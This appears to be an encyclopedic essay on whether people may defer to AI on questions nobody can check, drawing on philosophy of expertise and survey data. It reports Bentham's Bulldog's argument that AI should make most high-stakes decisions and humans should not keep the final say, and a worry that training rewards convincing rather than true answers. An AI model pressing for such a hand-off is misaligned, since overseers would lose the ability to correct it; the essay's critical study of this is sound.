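# Trusting AI on Questions Humans Cannot Check: The Analogy with Relying on Philosophers and Other Experts

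## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long debated when a person may rely on testimony, meaning another's statement taken as a ground for belief. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, history or distant countries rests on testimony. The question now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, including ethics and philosophy, where there is no agreed method for confirming an answer. Some people conclude that humans should not rely on an AI's verdict in such subjects. One possible reply is that society already relies on doctors, lawyers and other experts whom laypeople cannot check, because laypeople lack the knowledge needed to assess the expert's reasoning on the matter in hand. Judging that reply requires a clear idea of what makes a question impossible to check and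 what it means to rely on someone.

### Uncheckable questions

Other engineers can check the designers' calculations of how much traffic a new bridge will carry. Once the bridge is in use, even someone with no training can see whether it stands.

A diagnosis is harder to check. Suppose a doctor blames a patient's rash on a new medicine. If the rash fades after the patient stops taking it, that is some evidence that the doctor was right, but many rashes fade anyway. Laboratory tests and the records of many patients provide more evidence, so doctors and researchers can learn which diagnoses tend to be right, even if this patient never learns whether his was.

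A digital mind is a computer system that may have experiences or interests of its own. It has moral status if people ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. No known outcome would show whether it does. An engineer could record every calculation in the system and still not know whether any experience goes with it, or whether experience is what matters. Asking the system does not settle the question either. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper from Williams College, argues that people accept AI systems' reports about facts but dismiss out of hand the same systems' reports about their inner states, and that this habit cannot responsibly track the truth. The paper also concedes that every training regime taints testimony, so a system's report or denial of suffering may reflect only what its developers trained it to say.

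An uncheckable question is one whose answer humans cannot confirm by observation, by proof, or by following and assessing the reasoning themselves. Many beliefs that go beyond observation are still checkable. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks he knows that stars go on existing after they leave the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Nobody can observe either fact now, but anyone can follow the reasons for believing it. He thinks philosophers know some less obvious things in a similar way, such as that logical positivism is false. Logical positivism is roughly the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if experience could verify it or it is true by definition.

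If he is right, some philosophical questions are checkable, but the hard ones are not. Population ethics, for example, compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Totalism ranks these outcomes by total welfare alone, whereas critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare passes some threshold. Philosophers who have spent careers on these theories have read one another's arguments and still disagree. When able readers follow the same reasoning and reach different conclusions, following it does not confirm an answer.

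The definition covers only what humans as a whole cannot check, which is much less than what a given layperson cannot check. A patient cannot assess a cardiologist's reading of a scan, but another cardiologist can. Many practical questions also have both a checkable part and an uncheckable one. In *Deference to Experts*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist who has expertise on how COVID-19 spreads, but no special expertise on how to balance the risk of infection against disruption to a child's education.

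### Deference

Deference means adopting a source's verdict because the source gave it, not because one has judged the reasons for it. Suppose a chatbot tells three people that deleting a certain AI system would be wrong, and explains why. A lawyer works through the reasons and agrees because she finds them sound. She would still agree if she learned that a random generator had produced the text. A nurse already has a view, and the chatbot's opinion moves him a little, as a colleague's might. A student cannot follow the reasons and believes the conclusion because the chatbot reached it. Only the student defers, because the argument convinced the lawyer and the nurse treated the chatbot's opinion as one consideration among several.

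Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson facing an expert should behave like the nurse or like the student. Worsnip describes a "strong view", on which laypeople should set their own judgment aside entirely and believe what the experts say. Its defenders argue that laypeople judge the evidence less reliably than experts do, so factoring in their own judgment mostly adds error. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that the strong view gives the wrong result when an expert says something obviously absurd.

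The Munich philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, carries this dispute over to machines. He considers and rejects "AI preemptionism", the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. On his alternative the output is a weighty reason that joins the user's others. The user still defers by default, but withholds or revisits that deference in any of four situations:

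- the claim lies outside the system's validated domain;
- evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange has in mind fields such as medical imaging, where researchers can compare a system's output with what later proved to be the case. Nobody can validate a system this way on questions of moral status, such as the digital mind's, because validation needs known answers. So although Lange's rule supports deference about X-rays, as it stands it does not justify deference on questions humans cannot check.

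### The 2026 debate on handing decisions to AI

In 2026 several writers debated deference of this kind on a very large scale, much of it in the newsletter and podcast of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a June essay for the newsletter, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions in place of humans, because they could surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed, and because moral errors will do more damage as technology advances. As an example from population ethics, he suggests that if totalism is true, the world that critical-level theories rank as ideal might contain something like 1% of the value it could have had.

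He sets conditions first. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. They should have stable preferences, stay open to revising their values, be intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and have done well on lower-stakes work such as running a company. They should also be good at philosophy, which people might establish by surveying professional philosophers or building benchmarks.

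Some of the decisions Bentham's Bulldog has in mind depend on questions humans cannot check. He wants AI systems to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among human values. To find out whether a conclusion was objectively true or merely one the AI favoured, he says, people would ask the AI, once they had some assurance of its philosophical aptitude. He recommends that people defer to the AI fully, even if only after a period of testing and consultation. If humans kept the final say permanently, he expects they would ignore the AI's advice on the moral errors that most need correcting, because those are the errors they are least willing to correct.

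Others in the debate doubted that people can get this assurance. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to AI safety, discussed on Forethought's podcast whether people must solve metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it arrives at answers) before they can trust AI on crucial questions about the long-run future. Another episode was about whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level.

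The question arises even without a formal transfer of power. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has written that it hopes Claude will be a good agent by the standards of a "true, universal ethics", if there is one; Bentham's Bulldog quotes the passage with approval. The researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expected AI advice to spread into fields that people now regard as matters of subjective judgment, including philosophy, and asked how those who might benefit could know that they can trust it. Ordinary users seldom check even what they easily could. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a figure of less than 1% of searchers clicking through from Google's AI-written summaries to verify them against the source. The figure does not measure how many of the others believed what they read, but it suggests that a habit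 of checking will not protect people when checking becomes impossible.

### The argument against trusting AI

The case against deferring to AI on such questions starts from how developers train the systems. In part of the training, answers are scored by people, or by software that imitates people's ratings, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what scores well. The argument below is a reconstruction of a common worry in explicit steps.

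1. On an uncheckable question, humans cannot confirm whether an AI's answer is true.
2. Training rewards answers that look right to humans.
3. So on uncheckable questions training favours convincing answers, whether or not they are true.
4. So the fact that an AI's answer is convincing is only weak evidence that it is true.
5. So humans should not adopt an AI's verdict on an uncheckable question on the strength of how convincing it is.

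The move from the third step to the fourth relies on the principle that a convincing answer supports a conclusion only to the extent that true answers convince more often than false ones. Collapses and recalculation expose false answers about bridges, and raters who know this can mark those answers down. Nothing exposes false answers about moral status, so a system that has become good at sounding right will sound right whether or not its answers are true.

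This argument is about what humans can tell, so it would hold even if AI systems had the answers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that humanity could, at least in principle, develop systems that answer the important moral questions correctly. If it did, people would still have to distinguish such a system from one that had only learned to write persuasive moral philosophy, and reading the two systems' essays might not be enough.

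The claim about training is probably the weakest step in the argument. Developers also train systems on mathematics and programming, where a program can test the answer and a persuasive wrong answer is not rewarded. Those skills might extend to philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to human evolution, which rewarded reproduction yet left people with some ability to recognize philosophical truths. He grants, though, that good reasoning from wrong starting points might produce only a more consistent set of errors.

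The conclusion applies to the lawyer in the earlier example as well as the student, since the lawyer trusted her own sense that the argument was sound, but it does not rule out indirect checks. An indirect check is evidence about a source's reliability, such as its record, its incentives or what its critics say, rather than evidence about the answer. Laypeople often judge human experts this way, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman has sorted the evidence available to them into five kinds.

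### The reply from expertise

Human philosophers, after all, also win posts and publications by writing what looks right to other humans. If that were enough to make a source untrustworthy, it would count against them too. This thought leads to the reply, which has three steps:

1. People rightly rely on experts whose answers they cannot check.
2. AI systems stand to people as those experts do.
3. So people may rightly rely on AI systems whose answers they cannot check.

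This version of the reply is also a reconstruction, though Lange comes closest to stating it. He writes that people trust doctors, lawyers and auditors, often without understanding any of their exact reasons, and that the gap between some AI systems and their users is similar to the gap between experts and laypeople. He does not extend the point to philosophy, and he thinks few current systems would easily meet his requirements even in fields where checking is possible.

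Bentham's Bulldog supports the same view with two analogies. He observes that citizens in a representative democracy already let elected politicians decide for them, and that giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would not improve Carlsen's play. Both analogies are persuasive because people can see the results. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm that Carlsen has won, and voters can observe at least some of what a government's policies do and can vote it out. Neither analogy shows that it is wise to hand over a decision when no one will ever see a result.

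The reply can also seem stronger than it is because "rely" has two meanings. If it means giving an expert's opinion some weight, the first step is hard to deny, but the conclusion is only that AI may be one adviser among several, which is much weaker than the hand-off proposal requires. If it means deferring to the expert, the conclusion is strong enough, but the first step needs a defence.

A critic of the reply can start by attacking that defence. Doctors, lawyers and auditors work largely on questions that somebody can check, so the relevant experts for the comparison are philosophers, and it is doubtful whether people defer to philosophers or should. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that people generally do not take expert testimony on non-empirical matters very seriously. He treats this as a reason to let AI decide, since people would not listen to its advice. But his remark also undercuts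 any appeal to an existing practice of trusting moral experts. If the critic is right, the analogy gives no reason to trust AI, though AI may still be no worse a guide than a philosopher.

A critic can also question the likeness between AI systems and experts, accepting that laypeople should sometimes defer to philosophers but denying that the same goes for machines. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, defends a modest version of this view. It grants that a good argument is good whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and a limited grasp of anything outside their own specialism, so they use authorship to decide how far to trust the details, and the post argues that a human philosopher's name is better evidence for this than a language model's. Its reason is that human experts think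 differently and better than language models, which may not stay true beyond the next few generations of systems. Other differences do not depend on which of the two reasons better. Human experts share a nature with the people they advise, their powers of persuasion are limited, and outsiders can often see their incentives. There are also many human experts, who form their views with some independence and disagree in public.

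## The case that relying on AI is like relying on experts

The argument that relying on AI is like relying on experts assumes that people are right to defer to experts whose answers they cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig gave an influential defence of this claim in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). If he is right, users' inability to follow an AI's reasoning is not by itself an objection to accepting its answer.

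### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

Hardwig begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also suspects, because he struggled with first-year calculus, that he could never follow the case for relativity, however long he worked at it.

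Hardwig thinks it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient what is causing his irregular heartbeat. The patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis if he has good reason to believe that the cardiologist has good reason to believe it. His reasons concern the cardiologist, such as her training and the examination she has done. They add nothing to the medical evidence, but Hardwig argues that they are still good reasons, even if the patient could never understand the cardiologist's own. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

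On Hardwig's view, the patient should not make up his own mind about the diagnosis. He may raise objections, but the cardiologist and her colleagues must judge them, and he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him. He may refuse to defer if he has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying, or covering for her peers.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reports an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and others had already spent about as long preparing the equipment. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and isolated 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person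 can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

### Rival experts and five kinds of evidence

Hardwig says little about how a layperson gets good reasons for trusting an expert. He admits that a patient with conflicting medical opinions faces an "often excruciating practical problem", and says only that the patient should not solve it by diagnosing himself. The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

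Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. He objects to Hardwig's description of laypeople's trust as "blind". Someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed might believe a bystander who is describing the passing traffic, but he should stop if he learns that the bystander is wearing a blindfold, even though he has learned nothing about the traffic itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to this literature, distinguishes assessing the issue oneself from assessing the people who testify about it, and grants that the first approach is extremely unpromising because training gives experts such an advantage.

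Some philosophers would let the layperson off more lightly. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. If that entitlement extended to machines, a chatbot's word would count for something before anyone had tested it. Goldman points out, however, that such principles are no help when two sources contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. He lists five kinds of evidence that might decide between them:

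1. the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other;
2. agreement from further experts;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", people who can judge who is an expert, including the degrees and licences they award;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

### A patient with two diagnoses

Suppose a man has had a swollen knee for two months. Dr Allen says he has Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, and prescribes antibiotics. Dr Brandt says he has rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, and prescribes a drug that suppresses the immune system. If Allen is right, Brandt's drug could make the man's condition worse.

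Allen's main argument is a positive blood test. Brandt replies that the test detects antibodies, which can stay in the blood for years after an infection has gone. Goldman calls claims like these "esoteric", meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. But the patient can notice that Brandt answers each of Allen's points while Allen answers none of Brandt's. From this he can infer that Brandt probably knows more and is therefore more likely to have the correct diagnosis. The patient should discount speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too.

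The patient then learns that four other doctors side with Allen. If all four work at Allen's clinic and simply repeat Allen's opinion, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether or not Allen was right. Brandt has a specialist certificate in joint diseases, which means that established specialists were satisfied with Brandt's grasp of the field's methods and basic facts.

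Allen also owns the clinic and charges for long courses of antibiotics. Goldman thinks a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert with no bias over one with a clear bias. An interest can distort even an honest expert's opinion. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Allen and Brandt are harder to compare if Brandt takes fees from the maker of the arthritis drug. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which of them are, and suggests that laypeople are often in this situation.

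Finally, the patient can ask how Allen's and Brandt's earlier patients fared. Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get, but judging experts' past answers seems to require expertise. His solution is that anyone can later check some claims that only experts can assess now. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Similarly, a layperson can often see that a treatment worked and infer that the doctor who chose it knew something. One recovery proves little, but a doctor who repeatedly picks the right treatment out of thousands is unlikely to be guessing.

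A good record also supports the other kinds of evidence, because laypeople who have established that some experts are reliable have reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend. Goldman admits that laypeople can seldom look up records. For example, a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot investigate their past cases. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### The same evidence about an AI

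If the patient instead gets the two knee diagnoses from two chatbots, he can look for the same five kinds of evidence. The chatbots' track records may be easier to obtain than the doctors', because researchers can test both systems on thousands of old cases in which the true diagnosis later became clear, and compare the scores. No patient could test Allen and Brandt in a similar way. The researchers do have to make sure that the cases were not in either system's training data. Published test results can also serve some of the purpose of a doctor's licence.

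The companies' interests also matter. Neither company is likely to gain much from the diagnosis of one knee, but on other questions the conflict of interest is plain. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman imagined someone who is deciding how to regulate OpenAI and consults ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes. Agreement between the two chatbots would be some evidence if each would have caught the other's mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they had learned the same mistakes from the same text.

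The comparison between AI and doctors is weakest when it comes to argument. A doctor who immediately answers every objection has most likely thought about those objections before. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to nearly everything, so a patient can infer much less from its answers.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects more broadly that generative systems have no internal place "where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". The paper uses "epistemia" to describe plausible language taking the place of evaluating a claim, and holds that the problem persists even when the systems are accurate. This threatens the analogy because Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, and if the paper is right, a chain that ends in a chatbot does not.

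Yet people are justified in relying on barometers, which cannot defend their readings, because the readings have matched the weather. Some accounts of expertise would let an AI qualify as an expert on similar grounds. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a "novice-oriented" account, on which an expert is anyone with the capacity to help laypeople cognitively. This definition does not mention understanding or the ability to test claims internally. But the help has to succeed, so a system that gave convincing wrong answers would not be an expert. The analogy with experts therefore holds up well for diagnoses, provided that someone has tested the system's accuracy.

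### Knowledge that nobody can verify

Philosophy has no old cases with known answers, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could still know philosophical truths. He says humans know many things they cannot directly verify, and whatever lets them do so could plausibly be reproduced in AI. Besides the examples of the star and the leprechaun, he says we know that the universe is billions of years old and did not come into existence five minutes ago with signs of age already in place. He also claims to know some contested things, such as the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In it, experimenters toss a coin, wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. He is sure that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, though many philosophers say one half.

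Evolution produced this ability only as a by-product, but he argues that developers would be aiming at something much closer to philosophical competence. He therefore expects that AI could eventually surpass humans at it.

He considers the objection that humans have insight into morality only because moral facts depend on human attitudes. If so, it would be no surprise that humans know these facts, and machines might not have the same ability. He replies that this cannot explain how humans know whether God exists or what time is, since neither depends on anyone's attitudes. He adds that if morality did depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, AI would have an easier task, because what people would value can be verified.

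Another worry is that solving some philosophical problems may require consciousness. A system that had never felt pain might not be able to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that systems trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions anyway, and notes that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. If that is not enough, he says, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. That would require deciding which systems are conscious, which is hard, as the example of the digital mind in the previous section shows.

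He says the argument is not "completely dispositive", since humans and AIs differ in important ways. He is also counting on advanced AI to help invent better ways of training philosophical ability, but concedes that this might be impossible, or might require people who can already answer unverifiable questions. If AI systems were only somewhat better than the best philosophers, he expects that they would still fail to converge on the hard questions, and that most of the future's potential value would probably be lost. He would still prefer them to human decision-makers.

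The examples Bentham's Bulldog gives are not equally useful to his argument. The questions about the leprechaun and the age of the universe can be checked, so getting them right is little evidence that someone can answer questions that can't be. The Sleeping Beauty problem is closer to the hard questions of ethics, but it is much less clear that anybody knows the answer. Philosophers who answer one half have the same human faculties as those who answer one third. Bentham's Bulldog invites readers who disagree with his answer to substitute their own example. But if each reader has a different list of things that philosophers know, there is no agreed list to test an AI against.

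Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an AI could have good reasons for a philosophical belief. On Hardwig's account, a layperson also needs good reasons to believe that this particular AI has them.

### Where nobody can check

Hardwig limits his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, but this does not exclude philosophy, since he counts sound arguments as evidence. However, he thinks an expert's opinion is less likely to be mistaken than a layperson's when sustained inquiry is both necessary for settling the question and effective at settling it. The persistent disagreements in population ethics put in doubt whether long inquiry is effective there. He also says that when the best experts are divided, a rational layperson should suspend belief or, if he must choose, admit that his choice has no rational basis. By Hardwig's own advice, then, a user who wants to know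 which theory of population ethics is true should suspend judgment, unless there is reason to think that the AI is a better judge than the philosophers who disagree.

Goldman's track records won't supply that reason either. Ordinary people will eventually be able to see whether a prediction about the eclipse was right, but they will never be able to see in the same way whether a digital mind has moral status. The lack of track records also weakens other evidence that depends on them. Goldman says that established records lay the foundation for "a legitimate use of numbers", meaning the number of experts on each side. If nobody has a record on moral status, laypeople lack that foundation for counting experts, and they have no tested experts to tell them which other experts to believe.

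The remaining kinds of evidence are more useful. Even people who don't know the answer to a question can take into account that a company earning money from its AI systems has an interest in that answer. But a disinterested source can still be wrong. Users can also notice when a system contradicts itself or has no reply to an objection. This helps them reject bad advisers, but not determine which of two consistent and well-defended verdicts is true.

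Bentham's Bulldog has a proposal that might repair the appraisals. He thinks that people can recognize better philosophy than they can write. If so, philosophers could grade AI systems and help developers improve them until the systems were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems could then grade the next generation, and so on. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The graders would also be judging skill in reasoning, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want them to mark a system down merely for reaching conclusions they reject. He admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case they would get the same grade even though at least one of them was wrong.

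Part of the analogy still holds, given Goldman's distinction between a field's "primary" and "secondary" questions. Primary questions are the ones its researchers want to answer, such as whether a digital mind has moral status. Secondary questions are about what evidence and arguments exist and what leading researchers think of them. Someone who is an expert only on the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. People can check an AI's answers to secondary questions against the literature, and specialists can say whether it has left out an important objection. So a user may reasonably rely on a well-tested system to explain the debate about moral status, much as he would rely on a good textbook, but this is very different from accepting the system's own answer to the primary question.

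In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why outsiders struggle to identify the real experts in some fields. Most people cannot judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them reason to trust the profession and its licences. Outsiders have no such test for particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to another field that has one. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples, and perhaps philosophy. An AI's record on checkable questions might provide such a link, if its skill at those questions carries over to philosophy.

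Nguyen thinks advice on an island can still be useful, because someone with fairly good moral judgment may be able to pick a good moral adviser. But he concludes that experts there "cannot act as safety nets". A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse. This can happen without laziness or malice, because people's mistakes affect whom they trust, and the people they trust then confirm the mistakes. Someone who chooses among AI systems by how sensible their moral answers seem is in the same position. If his moral views are badly wrong, the system he trusts most is likely to give answers that reflect the same errors.

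## How much people defer to philosophers

The reply from expertise is much weaker if people do not in fact defer to philosophers. Researchers have asked people how far they would trust another person's moral opinion, whom they regard as a moral expert, and what they think of moral advice written by a chatbot.

### Trust in moral and factual testimony

The philosopher Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Someone unsure whether to eat a steak types in the question and acts on the answer. Howell, like many philosophers, thought there was something wrong with using such an app, although hardly anyone objects to Google Maps. James Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, tested whether people in general share this reaction.

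Andow collected answers from 301 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person to one topic: whether a painting is large, whether a painting is beautiful, or whether an action is immoral. Participants imagined that a friend had told them, for example, that a particular action was immoral. They rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, whether it would be legitimate to form an opinion solely on the friend's word, and whether they would then know that the action was immoral. They also answered the same two questions about forming an opinion from first-hand experience.

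| Average rating | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate to rely on a friend's word | −1 | −32 | −48 |
| Legitimate to rely on first-hand experience | 47 | 31 | 56 |
| Would know from a friend's word | 47 | −22 | −38 |
| Would know from first-hand experience | 46 | 37 | 53 |

Participants thought they could know the size of a painting about as well from a friend's word as from their own experience. They tended to deny that a friend's word would give them moral knowledge. But they gave first-hand experience a positive rating on every topic, so they did not think moral knowledge was out of reach.

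To find reasons for the gap, Andow also had participants rate how often people disagree about such matters, how often people lie about them or pretend to be good judges of them, and whether there is any fact to be right about. Participants given the moral questions reported more disagreement and more deception than those given the questions about size. Perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of the difference in legitimacy between moral and factual testimony, and perceived deception for about 35%. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added. Neither belief explained the difference in the knowledge ratings.

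Doubts about whether there are moral facts did not explain the gap, but Andow warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result because of the examples he used. His moral example was whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and nearly everyone thinks that question has a right answer. His factual example was whether the Empire State Building is large, which depends on what it is compared with.

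If people distrust moral testimony partly because they expect disagreement and dishonesty, they might trust a source they believed was honest and that other good sources agreed with. Andow's experiment cannot settle this. He assigned topics at random but not beliefs, so he could not show that changing someone's beliefs would change their trust. His participants were also judging a friend, who may know no more about morality than they do, and someone could ignore a friend's moral opinions but still take a philosopher's seriously.

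### Whom people regard as moral experts

A popular German newspaper carried a weekly column in which Dr Erlinger answered readers' moral questions, such as whether a parent may read the diaries of a son who has died. Erlinger has doctorates in medicine and law but is not a philosopher. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, use his column to introduce the question of what makes people accept someone as a moral expert.

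In a pilot study, 47 people on Mechanical Turk listed groups or professions that they considered moral experts. Of the 116 answers, 39 were religious figures or institutions, 24 were police, judges or other officials of the law, and 19 were social workers. Philosophers received eight mentions, the same number as medical staff. When participants rated how much various traits matter in a moral expert, they put knowledge of human nature and experience of moral decisions at the top, and a degree in philosophy almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. In the same study, 38% said that moral expertise was a real kind of expertise, 26% said it was not, and the rest were unsure.

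Schmittat and Burgmer then had 203 people picture either a moral, medical, scientific or philosophy expert and rate that person on a long list of characteristics. Participants credited moral experts and philosophy experts with similar levels of formal qualification and careful thinking, but thought moral experts had clearly better character and cared more about other people. In the last study, nearly 300 people divided 100 points between virtuous character and formal qualifications, according to how much of each an expert should have. On average, they gave character 58 points for a moral expert and 32 for a medical expert.

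People seem to judge other kinds of expert differently. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments in which a total of 413 participants formed impressions of a financial adviser, a car mechanic or a physician. These impressions depended most on whether the expert had solved the client's problem. Participants thought badly of an expert who had failed, even if the expert had meant well.

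A likely reason for the contrast is that a customer can see whether the car now starts, but nobody can check moral advice that way. People may therefore fall back on the adviser's character, which they can at least observe. In Goldman's terms, they lack a track record and use character as a rough substitute for evidence about interests and biases. Character is some evidence of honesty, but much weaker evidence that the adviser knows the answer to a hard question. A kind and patient social worker, for example, may have no idea whether a digital mind has moral status.

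Schmittat and Burgmer point out that their question is also ambiguous. A "moral expert" might be someone who gives good advice about moral problems or someone who behaves exceptionally well, and people who had the second meaning in mind would naturally mention character. The larger studies also gave participants examples of moral experts (an ethicist on a commission, a religious professional and a judge), which may have affected their answers. People can also call someone a moral expert without adopting that person's opinions.

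The people whom the public names as moral experts are less sure of their own expertise. Schmittat and Burgmer told 27 German judges that laypeople had named judges as moral experts, and asked whether they saw themselves that way. The average answer was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. The judges made 50 suggestions of their own for moral experts, of which 22 were members of the clergy and six were philosophers.

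### Philosophers' views and public opinion

If people deferred to philosophers, public opinion would tend to resemble philosophers' opinion on questions where people knew what philosophers thought. In October and November 2020, academic philosophers answered up to 100 philosophical questions in the PhilPapers Survey. Of the 7,685 people invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it. More than half of these respondents worked in the United States, so American polls make a reasonable comparison.

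Among the philosophers, 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism, while 81% of American adults told Gallup in 2022 that they believed in God. About 45% of the philosophers thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, and 18% thought it wrong to eat any animal products. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan. Three-quarters of the philosophers considered the death penalty impermissible, while 55% of Americans in an autumn 2020 Gallup poll favoured it for murderers.

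These questions do not match exactly. Someone can think eating meat is wrong and still eat it, so the number of vegetarians understates the number of people who object to meat. But on both God and the death penalty the majorities are on opposite sides, and differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on God.

The gaps show that philosophers' conclusions have not become public opinion, but they are weak evidence about deference, because most people never learn what philosophers think. A churchgoer who has never heard that most philosophers are atheists has not refused to defer to them. People who already doubt that God exists may be more likely to become philosophers, in which case the gap in belief would have nothing to do with how the public treats philosophers' testimony.

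Agreement between philosophers and the public would be no better as evidence of deference. In the same survey, 95% of philosophers accepted that some adult humans are conscious, and the public presumably agrees, but nobody formed that belief by consulting a philosopher. A better test would be to tell people how philosophers' opinions divide on a question, measure how much those people's opinions change, and compare that with the effect of a similar report about doctors, for example.

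Even people who learned of the survey and wanted to defer would often find no majority view to adopt. Of the philosophers surveyed, 45% objected to eating meat and 48% thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products. On the theory of right action, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which centres on good character, 32% towards deontology, which centres on duties, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Some chose more than one theory. On the Sleeping Beauty problem, only 28% gave the answer of one third, which Bentham's Bulldog says he knows to be correct. Another 19% said one half, and most of the rest endorsed neither answer. The question closest to the case of the digital mind was whether some future AI systems will be conscious, which 39% accepted or leaned towards and 27% rejected or leaned against.

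The survey's organisers say that philosophers' views might be a guide to the truth if philosophy tended to converge on the truth, but that it is not clear whether it does. They do not present the survey's results as such a guide.

### Philosophers on committees and commissions

Institutions regularly ask philosophers for moral advice in one setting, the ethics commission or committee. Governments appoint commissions on subjects such as research on human beings, and hospitals and universities run ethics committees. According to Keith Dowding's *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* (2023), Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that about a third of the philosophers they surveyed had served on or advised such a body at least once. Three philosophers have chaired Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body whose reports the British government treats as authoritative.

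Dowding, of the Australian National University, argues that this is not the practice the reply needs, although it looks like it at first. He distinguishes two reasons for accepting an authority. People give an expert "content authority" when they accept what she says because she knows more about the subject than they do. They give a body "governance authority" when they follow its decisions because it is better for somebody to decide than for nobody to. Engineers have content authority. Dowding thinks that ethics bodies have only governance authority, apart from any authority their members have on factual and technical matters.

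Hospital and university committees are his clearest example. Suppose an ethics committee rejects a researcher's plan to test a drug on patients. She abandons the trial, perhaps after appealing, because the hospital's rules require the committee's consent, but she may still think the committee made a moral mistake. Like a building inspector, the committee interprets laws and regulations, and she obeys it for the same sort of reason that a builder obeys the inspector. She has followed its instructions without adopting its verdict, so she has not deferred to it.

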